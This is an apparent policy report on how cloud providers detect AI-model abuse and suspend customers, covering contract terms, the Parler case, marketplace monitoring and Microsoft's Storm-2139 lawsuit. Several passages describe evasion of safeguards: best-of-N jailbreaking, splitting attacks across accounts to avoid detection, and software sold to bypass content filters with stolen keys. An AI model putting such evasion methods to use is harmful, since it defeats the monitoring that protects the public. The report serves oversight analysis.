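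Google had tried to prevent such cases in 2018, after it switched off, without warning, a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. Within weeks it announced changes meant to end sudden suspensions, according to 9to5Google, and published them as *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). Railway plans to spread its databases across AWS and its own machines and keep Google as a backup, rather than rely on another promise. At least one of its customers had already moved to Azure by then, InfoQ reported.

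### Copies, reservations and unfinished work

Large customers often run the same service in several regions so that it survives the loss of a data centre. If a host stops machines or cuts quotas in one region, the traffic may move to another. The host therefore has to find every copy, and quickly if the customer's software moves work automatically. Closing the account avoids this search, which makes it tempting in an emergency.

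Reserved capacity makes a suspension harder to undo. Some customers reserve a block of AI chips for months. While they are suspended, the host can leave those chips idle or rent them to someone else. If it rents them out, a customer who wins an appeal may get its account back but find no chips free to run its model.

A host that suspends a model can miss its fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data. These versions usually have their own identifiers, so disabling only the original model's identifier may leave them running. If the original is dangerous, its fine-tuned versions probably are too, so the host needs a record of which ones exist. The host should disable them but keep the files, because deleting them would destroy evidence and the customers' training work.

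Agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands or sending messages, are the most awkward case. Cutting off the model prevents it from choosing the next step but does not reverse earlier ones. A machine that the agent rented will still be on, and a file transfer that it started may continue. The agent's software may be on the customer's computer, where it could call a different model. A host is more likely to stop a harmful agent if it also revokes the agent's credentials and blocks its open connections.

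Abruptly stopping a harmless agent can itself cause harm. If an agent loses access to its model while moving patient records between databases, half the records may end up in the new database and half in the old. Letting the agent finish the step would avoid this, but a host can rarely tell from outside when a step is complete. When service returns, thousands of waiting agents may all retry at once, a risk Railway also faced with its queued updates.

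### A hospital firm and an abuser on one account

Suppose a Google Cloud reseller has put two customers in the same project, each with its own access key. One is a software firm whose program helps hospital doctors write notes. The program uses a marketplace model and stores the notes in the project. The other customer uses the same model to write fraudulent emails and also runs an open-weight model on rented machines.

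| Action by the host | What the abuser loses | What the hospital firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the abuser's key | The marketplace model, until it gets another key | Nothing |
| Cut the project's quota for the model to zero | The marketplace model | Its note-writing; doctors can still read old notes |
| Disable the model's identifier for the project | That model, until it switches to another | Its note-writing, until it switches to another model |
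| Stop the abuser's machines | The open-weight model only | Nothing |
| Block those machines' network traffic | Use of the open-weight model, once open connections end | Nothing |
| Make the project's storage read-only | The ability to save files; both models still answer | The ability to save new notes |
| Suspend the project | Everything in it | Everything in it, including access to old notes |
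| Suspend the reseller's billing account | Everything | Everything, along with all the reseller's other customers on that account |

The best choice is to both revoke the abuser's key and stop its machines, which cuts off its two models and leaves the doctors' program running. But the host needs to know which key and machines are the abuser's, and when customers share a project, the reseller may be the only one who knows. If the reseller had used a single key for both customers, revoking it would also have stopped the doctors' program.

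Giving each customer its own project would help a great deal, because Google could then suspend the abuser's project and leave the hospital firm's running. Separate projects would not protect the firm if Google suspended the shared billing account, which it might do if it suspected the reseller of fraud or the reseller stopped paying.

The reseller also has a limited power to intervene. It can suspend a single customer's sub-billing account, which prevents that customer from creating new virtual machines. According to Google Cloud, this does not completely interrupt active services, and the customer can still open and change its existing projects. The abuser could therefore keep using the machines it already had. The host can stop them, but if it does so by suspending the shared project, the hospital firm may not be able to appeal, because Google sends the notice and appeal instructions to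 the project's owner, here the reseller.

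## What do providers' contracts allow them to suspend?

Under their standard contracts, AWS, Google Cloud and the neocloud CoreWeave may suspend a customer who breaks their rules, either immediately or after a day's warning. AWS and CoreWeave can probably also suspend a customer whose model is doing serious harm without breaking any listed rule. But large AI developers often negotiate their own contracts. OpenAI's 2025 contract with CoreWeave bars CoreWeave from suspending OpenAI for misuse, even if the misuse is illegal.

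### The standard terms

AWS's Customer Agreement (2026) allows it to suspend a customer, or any of the customer's end users, "immediately upon notice" if it "reasonably" determines that their use of the service poses a security risk to anyone, could harm AWS's or other customers' systems, could expose AWS or a third party to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS can also suspend them for material breach, non-payment or insolvency. This power is wide because several of the grounds require only that something could happen, and AWS's judgement can be wrong as long as it is reasonable.

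Ending the contract is slower. AWS can do it for any reason with 30 days' notice. If it has suspended a customer, it can terminate immediately only when the problem can't be fixed or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days. It may also terminate immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which might include an informal request such as a phone call from an official. For prohibited content, AWS's service terms also provide a gentler procedure that gives the customer two business days to remove the material.

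Google usually warns customers first. It may suspend a customer who has not corrected a violation of its acceptable-use policy within 24 hours, according to *Google Cloud Terms*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contract changes. Google tells customers that it may skip the warning if a violation creates "an emergency security issue", and that it answers most appeals within two business days, compared with the three weeks its community manager mentioned in 2026. Since September 2026, Google has been able to terminate a contract immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's breach can't be cured, according to the wording reproduced by ConductAtlas (2026). Previously, the customer had 30 days to cure a breach.

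CoreWeave leaves more to its own judgement. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) lets it suspend or terminate a customer when it decides "in its good faith discretion" that the customer has violated the policy, even by accident. If a customer with reserved chips materially violates the *Terms of Service* (2022), CoreWeave can immediately suspend the customer's use of them and cancel the order from the end of that month. CoreWeave refunds the remaining months, but first deducts a charge for the months already used at its on-demand rates, so a customer who had reserved at a large discount might get little back.

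| | AWS | Google Cloud | CoreWeave (public terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible harm to systems, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment | Uncorrected violation of the acceptable-use policy, late payment | Violation of the acceptable-use policy in CoreWeave's judgement, non-payment |
| Notice period | None; AWS notifies the customer as it suspends | 24 hours to correct a violation | None for violations |
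| When it may act immediately | On any of its grounds | When a violation creates an emergency security issue | On any violation |
| Appeal | None in the suspension clause | To a Google reviewer | None in the acceptable-use policy |
| Liability for a mistaken suspension | No service credits or lost profits; other damages capped at 12 months' fees | Google disclaims warranties as far as the law allows | Credits for downtime, up to half the month's bill |

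A customer suspended by mistake is unlikely to be compensated. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the service being unavailable, and caps most other liability at the amount the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. If AWS suspended a company like Railway by mistake, the company could lose many of its own customers and have no claim for the lost revenue. The risk of a damages claim should therefore do little to deter AWS from acting on a reasonable suspicion, though AWS may have commercial reasons to hesitate.

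Microsoft relies more on controlling who gets access. It sells its marketplace models under its Product Terms and a Code of Conduct, but it also designates certain models as "Limited Access Services" and decides which customers are eligible for them. Customers also need its approval to turn off the content filters or change the abuse monitoring, and only those who work with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply. Screening customers this way may mean a provider has to suspend fewer of them later.

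A provider that withdraws a model from all customers may have to give them notice. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using, and so does Google Cloud unless it offers a similar replacement. It isn't clear whether one developer's model counts as a material function. If it does, AWS could rely on an exception for emergencies and Google on one for material security risks. Both also make an exception for complying with the law, which would have covered the removal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

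### Whose rules a marketplace customer must follow

A company that uses another developer's model through a marketplace must follow both the host's rules and the developer's. In the hospital example, the software firm that runs its note-taking program on Claude through Bedrock has accepted AWS's Customer Agreement and acceptable-use policy. It must also follow AWS's separate Responsible AI Policy, which covers all the AI services AWS provides, including third-party models (AWS, 2025). Among other things, the policy forbids intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking, harming people, deliberately bypassing a model's safety filters, and using AI to kill without human authorisation. If the firm's program started to suggest diagnoses, the firm would also have to assess the risks and arrange suitable human oversight.

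Under the "Third-Party Content" clause in AWS's Customer Agreement, third-party content is subject to both the agreement and any separate terms that come with it. By choosing Claude, the firm therefore accepts Anthropic's terms, including its use policy, along with AWS's, and must follow whichever terms are stricter. If the firm learns that a doctor using its program is violating the AWS agreement, it must immediately cut off that doctor's access.

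AWS and Anthropic can each enforce their own terms. But Anthropic can't see a customer's prompts on Bedrock or close the customer's account, so it would probably have to ask AWS to act. Where Anthropic runs the service itself, it can enforce its policy directly.

The Responsible AI Policy covers only AI services that AWS provides. If a customer rents an ordinary virtual machine from AWS and installs a downloaded model on it, only the general agreement and the acceptable-use policy apply.

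### Harm that no rule forbids

Suppose a company rents servers from a cloud provider and uses its own model to advise patients on how much medicine to take. A fault makes the model recommend dangerous doses, and people fall ill. The company denies that its model is to blame and leaves it running. The company meant no harm and pays its bills, and the provider's list of prohibited uses doesn't include bad medical advice.

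AWS could suspend the company under the liability clause. A patient might sue AWS or a clinic that relied on the model, and the clause requires only that the use "could" expose one of them to liability. The security-risk clause fits less well, because "security" in a cloud contract most naturally means the security of computers and data.

However, the liability clause applies only when there is a risk of a legal claim, and some serious harms give nobody a claim. For example, a customer might run its own model on a machine rented from AWS and flood an election campaign with misleading but lawful messages. AWS forbids intentional disinformation on its AI services, but that rule wouldn't apply here. If AWS had no other ground for suspension, it would have to terminate the contract with 30 days' notice, and the election might be over by then.

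CoreWeave has the clearest power to act in the medical case. Its list of forbidden uses, which it describes as "not exhaustive", includes activities that are "harmful to others" and content that creates a risk to anyone's physical safety or health. These rules are so broad that it is hard to cause serious harm without breaking one, but they also leave customers very dependent on CoreWeave's judgement.

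Google would have more difficulty, because both its 24-hour procedure and its power to suspend without warning depend on a violation of its policy or terms. Its best argument would probably be that the faulty advice violated the patients' legal rights, since Google Cloud forbids customers to use its services for that. That would be reasonable if the company had been negligent, but Google would have to make a legal judgement about a disputed medical harm with very little time to investigate.

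If the company had used a model that Microsoft itself sells in Foundry, it could point to Microsoft's statement that it permits all uses consistent with the Product Terms and Code of Conduct. Microsoft would then need to find a term in those documents that the company had violated.

The suspension clauses allow a provider to act but don't require it to. CoreWeave states in its policy that it has no obligation to investigate a suspected violation or act on it. The patients are not parties to the contract, so they probably couldn't use it to make the host stop the model.

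### Parler v. AWS

The best-known court test of a cloud provider's suspension clause concerned Parler, a social network that was popular with American conservatives and removed as few posts as it could. It had run on AWS since 2018. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account the next night because Parler had no effective way to control posts that incited violence. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January and sued the next morning.

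Parler argued that AWS had broken the contract by not giving it 30 days to correct any breach. It also accused AWS of unlawfully interfering with its business and of conspiring to help Twitter, a larger rival of Parler. It asked the court to make AWS restore its service while the case went on. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January, giving her reasons in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

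Rothstein found that Parler had relied on the 30-day clause and ignored the next one, which let AWS terminate the contract immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS had that right if Parler was in breach. Parler did not deny being in breach, and had acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might encourage violence. It offered no evidence that AWS had conspired with Twitter, whose main service did not yet run on AWS. Rothstein accepted that Parler's injuries might be irreparable, but Parler had admitted that money could make up for much of the harm. She also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content. Parler did not claim a violation of its constitutional right to free speech, which protects it only against the government.

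The ruling is encouraging for a host that wants to act quickly, but it came before either side had gathered evidence and was not a final decision on Parler's claims. The breach was also undisputed, so Rothstein did not have to decide how much evidence a host needs when the customer denies breaking the rules, as the company with the medical model would.

AWS's terms have also since changed in customers' favour. The old agreement let AWS suspend a customer who was "in breach", whereas the current one refers to "material breach". In 2021 AWS could terminate on the same grounds as it could suspend, so Rothstein did not have to decide which it had done. Under today's terms AWS could still suspend Parler overnight, but it would normally have to give Parler 30 days to fix its moderation before terminating the contract for that reason.

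Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and sued again in a Washington state court. The new complaint made 15 claims, including breach of contract, defamation and negligence, according to Law Street Media's *Parler Voluntarily Dismisses Federal Suit Against Amazon Web Services*. MyNorthwest reported that Parler had been back online with another host, SkySilk, since mid-February and now wanted damages instead of having its AWS service restored. After months of argument over which court should hear the case, Rothstein sent it back to the state court, according to The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court*. That is the last widely known step on the public record, and it leaves open whether AWS owed Parler anything.

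### What the largest developers negotiate

CoreWeave's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission include contracts with two large AI developers, OpenAI and Meta. Parts of both contracts are blacked out, but the suspension clauses are readable.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, denies CoreWeave most of the powers it has to suspend service to ordinary customers. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI if a court or law-enforcement order expressly requires it to, or if a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. It may also do so for agreed outages, for events beyond its control, and if OpenAI fails to pay undisputed fees. If OpenAI wants to fight a court order, CoreWeave must cooperate with its reasonable requests for help.

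CoreWeave can't suspend service or terminate the contract because OpenAI or its users break the law or violate the acceptable-use policy on CoreWeave's machines. Its "sole remedy" is to have OpenAI cover claims that other people bring against CoreWeave. Even when CoreWeave terminates for some other reason, it generally has to keep the service running for a transition period, the length of which is blacked out.

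If criminals were using an OpenAI model on these machines to break into hospitals, CoreWeave would therefore have to persuade OpenAI to stop them or wait for a binding order. An urgent phone call from officials, like the one Anthropic received on 12 June 2026, would not count as a binding order. CoreWeave could still switch off the machines in breach of the contract, but that could be very expensive because the cap on damages does not apply to wilful misconduct.

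The order forms and exhibits, which take precedence over the main text and are not in the filing, could contain exceptions. One of the exhibits is OpenAI's copy of the acceptable-use policy. But the clause on misuse applies "notwithstanding" anything to the contrary in the agreement, so it probably overrides any suspension power in that policy.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives Meta less protection than OpenAI got. CoreWeave can suspend service temporarily, "in CoreWeave's sole discretion", for emergency maintenance or to protect its own network and its suppliers' systems. It can also suspend Meta when a government demand requires it to. Violating the acceptable-use policy breaches the contract, and the attached policy contains CoreWeave's usual power to suspend. The difference suggests that OpenAI bargained for its protection and that neoclouds do not give it to every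 large customer.

The equivalent terms between hyperscalers and frontier developers do not appear to be public, including when AWS, Microsoft or Google may suspend Anthropic or OpenAI, how much notice they must give, and what they would owe for a mistaken suspension. The providers' standard contracts are a poor guide. Google's online terms, for example, don't apply to a customer who has signed a separate "offline" agreement for the same services. It is also not known whether AWS's contract with Anthropic would have let AWS remove Fable 5 against Anthropic's wishes.

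## How do cloud model marketplaces detect abuse, and who acts on it?

A host can suspend a customer for abuse only if it learns of the abuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use software to scan their marketplaces for abuse, and they usually ask the customer to explain what the software found before suspending anyone. An employee can check the software's findings only if the host has stored the prompts. Amazon stores no prompts for most models on Bedrock, and Microsoft and Google exempt many large customers from storage or human review. Anthropic monitors the use of Claude in Microsoft Foundry.

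### A request in Microsoft Foundry

Suppose a firm sells a coding assistant that runs on an OpenAI model in Foundry, and a user asks it to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Foundry checks the prompt and the answer as the model runs. In this step, which Microsoft calls content classification, classifiers look for several kinds of harm and grade the severity of each. A filter then blocks whatever exceeds the threshold the firm has chosen.

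The next step, abuse pattern capture, covers the firm's use of the service over time. An algorithm scores that use on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to jailbreak the model would raise the score. A single request for ransomware might have no consequences beyond the filter, because Microsoft aims the system mainly at "recurring" content and behaviour.

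Microsoft may then review a sample of the suspicious prompts and answers. By default, another AI model reviews them without keeping a copy. If that model's confidence is too low in a complicated case, a Microsoft employee may read them. For human review, Microsoft keeps prompts and answers in a separate store, and employees can open only what the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. They need a manager's approval each time and must use specially secured computers. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there.

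If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the firm that sells the assistant. The firm usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, but may not get one if the abuse is severe or keeps happening. Microsoft can then suspend the firm's access.

Customers who handle very confidential data can apply to Microsoft for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring. Applicants usually need a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme, and Microsoft may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Once Microsoft approves an application, it stops storing the customer's prompts for human review and its staff stop reading them. Automated review can continue as the model handles each prompt. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review again to lower the risk of a suspension.

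All this applies to models Microsoft sells itself, including OpenAI's. For other developers' models it hosts, Microsoft describes a real-time filter that works only if content filtering is switched on.

### The same request on Bedrock

If the firm ran its assistant on Bedrock, AWS employees usually couldn't read the request. AWS calls its approach "zero operator access", meaning the service's operators can't see customers' inputs or outputs. With Claude Opus 4.8, for example, AWS stores no prompts or answers, whatever retention setting the customer chooses. AWS says it "may use" automated abuse detection on Bedrock, but gives far less detail than Microsoft about how it works.

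AWS makes exceptions for particular models. For most OpenAI models, it keeps traffic for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it, so that software can analyse it later. The open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt. For Claude Fable, AWS keeps all traffic for the same period, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS may also store and review images sent to or produced by any model if they appear to show child sexual abuse, and may report them to the authorities.

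The rule for Fable was stricter when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, and customers could use the model on Bedrock only by switching on a setting called "provider_data_share". AWS explained at the launch that this setting let it pass their prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS has since dropped the sharing requirement, and customers now choose "aws_review", which lets AWS do the reviewing itself. The old setting still works, but AWS treats it the same as "aws_review". A customer who has chosen neither gets an error from Fable, and a company can stop all its staff from turning either one on.

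When AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the customer's account. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* asks customers to acknowledge such a report within 24 hours and, if they are still investigating, to estimate how many days they need. It then asks them to fix the problem and report back, or explain why they think there was no violation.

The report includes a small sample of prompt identifiers, which the customer can look up in its logs. But Bedrock's logging is off by default. If the coding firm never turned it on and kept no records of its own, the identifiers may refer to prompts that nobody saved. The firm would then struggle to find the user who wanted ransomware, and AWS would struggle to check the firm's explanation.

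### The same request on Google Cloud

Google treats models differently depending on who made them and how dangerous they might be, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Safety classifiers scan for abuse of ordinary Gemini models. If they find something suspicious, Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them and contact the customer. If the customer doesn't deal with the problem, Google may suspend their access to the marketplace or to all of Google Cloud.

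Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract that replaces the online terms, are exempt from this storage by default. In August 2026 Google Cloud also let other customers apply for an exemption through a form, but by November it no longer mentioned the form.

Google has a second set of rules for what it calls Google Frontier Models. The only model listed is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's own environment. Software splits the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that can reveal similar passages, and looks for patterns of use. Google employees have no right to read the logs of customers with a Master Agreement.

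The strictest rules cover other developers' most capable models, which Google calls Advanced AI. These include every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developer analyse them with automated tools. Google employees may read flagged prompts. For these models, a Master Agreement doesn't automatically exempt the customer, who needs the developer's approval and may not get it.

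Google also requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their retained data with Anthropic, a requirement that AWS has abandoned. But Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that the data stays in Google Cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data on Google's machines, though neither company gives that explanation. Google Cloud confirms that it can share logs for certain Advanced AI models with their developers.

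| Marketplace and models | What the monitoring stores | Who may read it | How a customer gets an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry: OpenAI and other models sold by Microsoft | Flagged or suspicious prompts and answers | Microsoft staff | Microsoft approves modified abuse monitoring |
| Foundry: Claude Fable | All prompts and answers, for 30 days | Anthropic's reviewers, normally only if flagged | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (described below) |
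| Bedrock: most models | Nothing, except suspected child abuse images | Nobody, with the same exception | No exemption needed |
| Bedrock: OpenAI models other than gpt-oss | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Nobody; software analyses it | AWS approves zero data retention |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| Google Cloud: ordinary Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Google staff | A Master Agreement |
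| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and the newest GPT models | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | The developer approves zero data retention |

### Why customers want exemptions

Many customers have good reasons not to let a host or developer keep their prompts. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a bank's may contain information that could move a share price. Rules often limit who can see such material, so an outside reviewer could put the customer in breach by reading it. Storing prompts also creates another copy that a thief could steal. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets a new supplier hold its data also has to tell all its own customers and update its contracts.

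As a user of Claude, Microsoft had similar concerns. In June 2026 it limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the 30-day retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relied on reporting by Reuters and The Verge.

On Bedrock, the original sharing rule removed one of the main reasons to buy Claude from AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that without AWS's data boundary, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". Some customers could limit the damage by allowing Fable only in accounts with an approved use and a signed data-processing agreement (InfoQ, 2026). AWS later switched to doing the reviews itself, which addresses much of the objection because customers that already trust AWS with their data don't have to trust another company.

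European customers who use Claude in Foundry also cannot keep the data processing in Europe. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported this concern, along with the concern that Anthropic processes the data, and quoted a Reddit user who said that a big Dutch bank did not allow Claude in Foundry. One anonymous comment is weak evidence about banks in general.

### What an exemption costs

Unless prompts are stored, nobody can review them later, which matters most when a harmful request looks the same as a legitimate one. A security tester hired to break into a hospital's network may send a model much the same prompts as a criminal would. Someone who read the whole conversation might find the hospital's written permission, or a plan to demand a ransom. Without that record, the host has to trust the customer's explanation or act on a classifier's score. An exemption can protect an abuser, but it can also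 make an honest customer more likely to lose its service by mistake. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, and tells exempt customers to be ready to answer its notices.

Detection software also works less well without stored prompts. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each variation may look unimportant on its own. A spying campaign may be even harder to notice, because the attackers can divide the work between many sessions and accounts.

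A host that keeps classifier scores but discards the text can still find some of these patterns. For example, a sudden run of high scores from one account would be suspicious. But scores don't help much when investigators discover a new kind of attack that the classifiers had missed. If the host had kept 30 days of prompts, investigators could search them for earlier uses of the technique and find out who was responsible, which they probably couldn't do with the scores alone.

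The exemptions at Microsoft and Google also depend largely on a customer's commercial relationship with the host. This is partly reasonable, because a host knows its biggest customers well and they have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. But a respectable software firm may have a million end users whom neither it nor the host has ever checked. An intruder who steals an exempt customer's key would also be exempt.

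In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a proposed compromise it had worked on with more than 100 customers and the three large hosts. The customer can keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. It sends its warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

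This should work well against stolen keys, since the customer and Anthropic both want to stop the thief. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model or ignores the warnings, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what would happen in those cases. The system is also still being built, and until the end of 2026 eligible customers on Bedrock can use Fable with zero data retention. Many of the largest users may therefore have no records for now, even though Anthropic considers the model risky enough to need 30 days of them.

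### Who acts on a warning

On Bedrock, AWS and Anthropic each know things that the other does not. AWS knows who pays for the account and what else the customer does there, such as renting many machines overnight. Anthropic knows more about Claude's weaknesses and sees new jailbreaks in its own products, but it can't see Bedrock prompts. When AWS took over the human review of Fable, customers gained privacy, but the new reviewers probably know the model less well.

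Dividing the work this way also makes it harder to find an attacker who uses several platforms. If someone spread a hacking campaign across Bedrock, Foundry and Anthropic's own service, AWS would see one part and Anthropic the other two. Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable applies on every platform, but it doesn't put the records in one place. The companies would have to compare what they had found, and privacy promises to customers limit what they can share.

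In Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude, reviews flagged content, and has most of the information relevant to detecting abuse. Even when Claude runs on Azure's machines and Anthropic stores the flagged prompts there, the classifier scores and account identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and volume of use. Anthropic can therefore investigate and cut off a customer without waiting for Microsoft. Microsoft says that it has not evaluated Anthropic's models and that customers should do their own safety testing.

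Google does more of the enforcement itself. Developers can help find abuse of Advanced AI models, but Google employees contact the customer and decide whether to suspend them. This seems the best of the three arrangements for catching a sophisticated abuser, because it combines the developer's tools with Google's knowledge of the account. It also involves the most monitoring of customers, by two companies at once.

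All three hosts also rely on the customer, because only the customer can identify its end users, so contacting the customer first makes sense. But if the customer is the one committing the abuse, an email warns them and could give them a few days to finish or move elsewhere. AWS's contract lets it suspend immediately on several grounds, without waiting for a reply, but its published procedure assumes that the customer is willing to help.

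### When the customer has trained the model

Some customers train their own version of a model but leave the host to run it, which falls between using a marketplace and renting a machine. For example, customers can use Amazon Nova Forge to build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models, then deploy them on SageMaker, an AWS service that manages the machines for them.

AWS uses only software to monitor Amazon Nova Forge models on SageMaker, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. Classifiers scan prompts and answers for harmful content, and AWS uses the results to look for recurring behaviour. AWS doesn't store the prompts or answers, and no employee can read them. If the system finds a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer about it, and may suspend the customer's access to SageMaker if the customer doesn't answer or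 won't comply.

Human review might be especially useful here, because further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards. A classifier trained on ordinary misuse may also have trouble with a model built for an unusual purpose, such as designing proteins. AWS can tell from a jump in the classifier's scores that something has gone wrong, but it would have to rely on the customer to explain why.

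AWS's rules for Nova Forge don't cover every model on SageMaker. If a customer deploys an open-weight model from another developer, it may not be monitored in this way, even though it runs on the same service and machines.

When a customer fine-tunes one of the models Microsoft sells, Microsoft Foundry also tests the result for harmful responses before deployment, and records only whether the customer may deploy it. The deployed model gets the same real-time filtering as the original. This test can catch a model that has lost its safeguards altogether, but it can't show what the customer will use the model for.

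### Published enforcement figures

AWS, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published how many customers they warned or suspended for misusing marketplace models in 2025 or 2026, or how many alerts were false. Their documentation explains what actions they may take, but the public cannot tell how often they act or how long it takes.

Developers publish a little more. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans in the second half. Banned users filed 35,000 appeals in the first period and 52,000 in the second, and Anthropic reversed its decision in about 3% of them in both periods. Anthropic (2026) also reported that the number of bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, to 11.4 million.

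These figures do not show how many bans involved customers of a cloud marketplace. They probably leave out suspensions on Bedrock, because AWS makes those. The large rise in 2026 is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have caught more abusers, but it also had more users, and one person can open thousands of fake accounts.

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers between February 2024 and October 2025, including scammers, hackers and covert influence operations (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts, and a network can have any number of accounts, so its total can't be compared with Anthropic's.

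Amazon says that when hotlines notified it of possible child sexual abuse material involving AWS customers in 2025, the customers resolved 91% of the cases without further intervention. The figure isn't specific to AI, but it supports contacting the customer first, at least for material that most businesses are anxious to remove.

In 2025, NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, received more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, 1.1 million of them from Amazon AI Services. According to press reports, Amazon's submissions came from material it had gathered to train AI models, so they are not evidence of how often Bedrock's monitoring detects abuse by customers.

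## What have providers achieved with lawsuits and takedowns against abusers?

Microsoft has used lawsuits to seize websites and servers from people who misused its AI models or sold services to criminals. The lawsuits disrupted these groups and sometimes revealed who ran them, but the suits took months to prepare. In the best-known AI case, against the group Storm-2139, Microsoft had stopped the misuse by replacing stolen keys about three months before it sued. The defendants in these cases were thieves, strangers and people using false identities, so the cases are a poor guide to how a host would treat an ordinary paying customer.

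### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using stolen customer access keys to make forbidden images with DALL·E, an OpenAI image model hosted in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a business that sold access to the model through these keys, along with software for getting around Microsoft's filters. Buyers did not need to know how to program. They made thousands of harmful images, and the customers who owned the keys paid for the images.

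Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three layers in the group. "Creators" wrote the software, "providers" adapted it and sold it, often at several prices, and "users" made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group had collected the keys from public websites, where careless customers had exposed them. But the complaint states that Microsoft does not know how the group got all of them.

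Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The amended complaint makes seven claims. One is under the main US anti-hacking law, and two are under a copyright law that forbids breaking the technical locks on software. Another is under trademark law, because the images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source. The fifth is under RICO, a law against organised crime that allows triple damages. The last two are under Virginia law, for interfering with Microsoft's computers and its customers' contracts. For each copyright claim, Microsoft could seek $200 to $2,500 per violation, and it alleged at least 2,500 violations, which comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million.

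Most of the defendants seemed to live abroad, so Microsoft had to show that a Virginia court had jurisdiction over them. It pointed out that the group used .org and .net web addresses, and that the organisations running both domains are based in Reston, Virginia. The group also saved its images on an AWS server in the state. As a fallback, Microsoft relied on a federal rule that lets a court consider a foreign defendant's links with the whole United States.

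The argument about web addresses would apply to almost anyone in the world with a .org website. In practice, though, the court's power over the companies in Virginia mattered more than its power over the defendants, because the organisation that runs .org has to obey an American judge even if a defendant in Iran doesn't.

The court issued a temporary restraining order, which lasts only a short time, and then a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends. These orders let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the dates of the filing and the seizure order's release. The table counts from 26 July 2024, the earliest date the complaint gives for the misuse.

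| Date | Step | Days since 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2024 | Microsoft discovers the misuse | About 0 |
| Second half of September 2024 | Replacing the stolen keys ends the misuse | 53 to 66 |
| 19 December 2024 | Microsoft sues under seal, meaning in secret | 146 |
| 10 January 2025 | The court makes the filings public | 168 |
| 27 February 2025 | Microsoft names four defendants | 216 |

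The September step is the most worrying, because Microsoft ran the model and could cancel any key, yet it needed more than seven weeks to stop a known abuser. Masada wrote that Microsoft revoked the group's access "upon discovery", but according to the complaint the scheme continued until at least 17 September. These accounts can both be true if the group kept switching to other stolen keys, which Microsoft then had to find one customer at a time.

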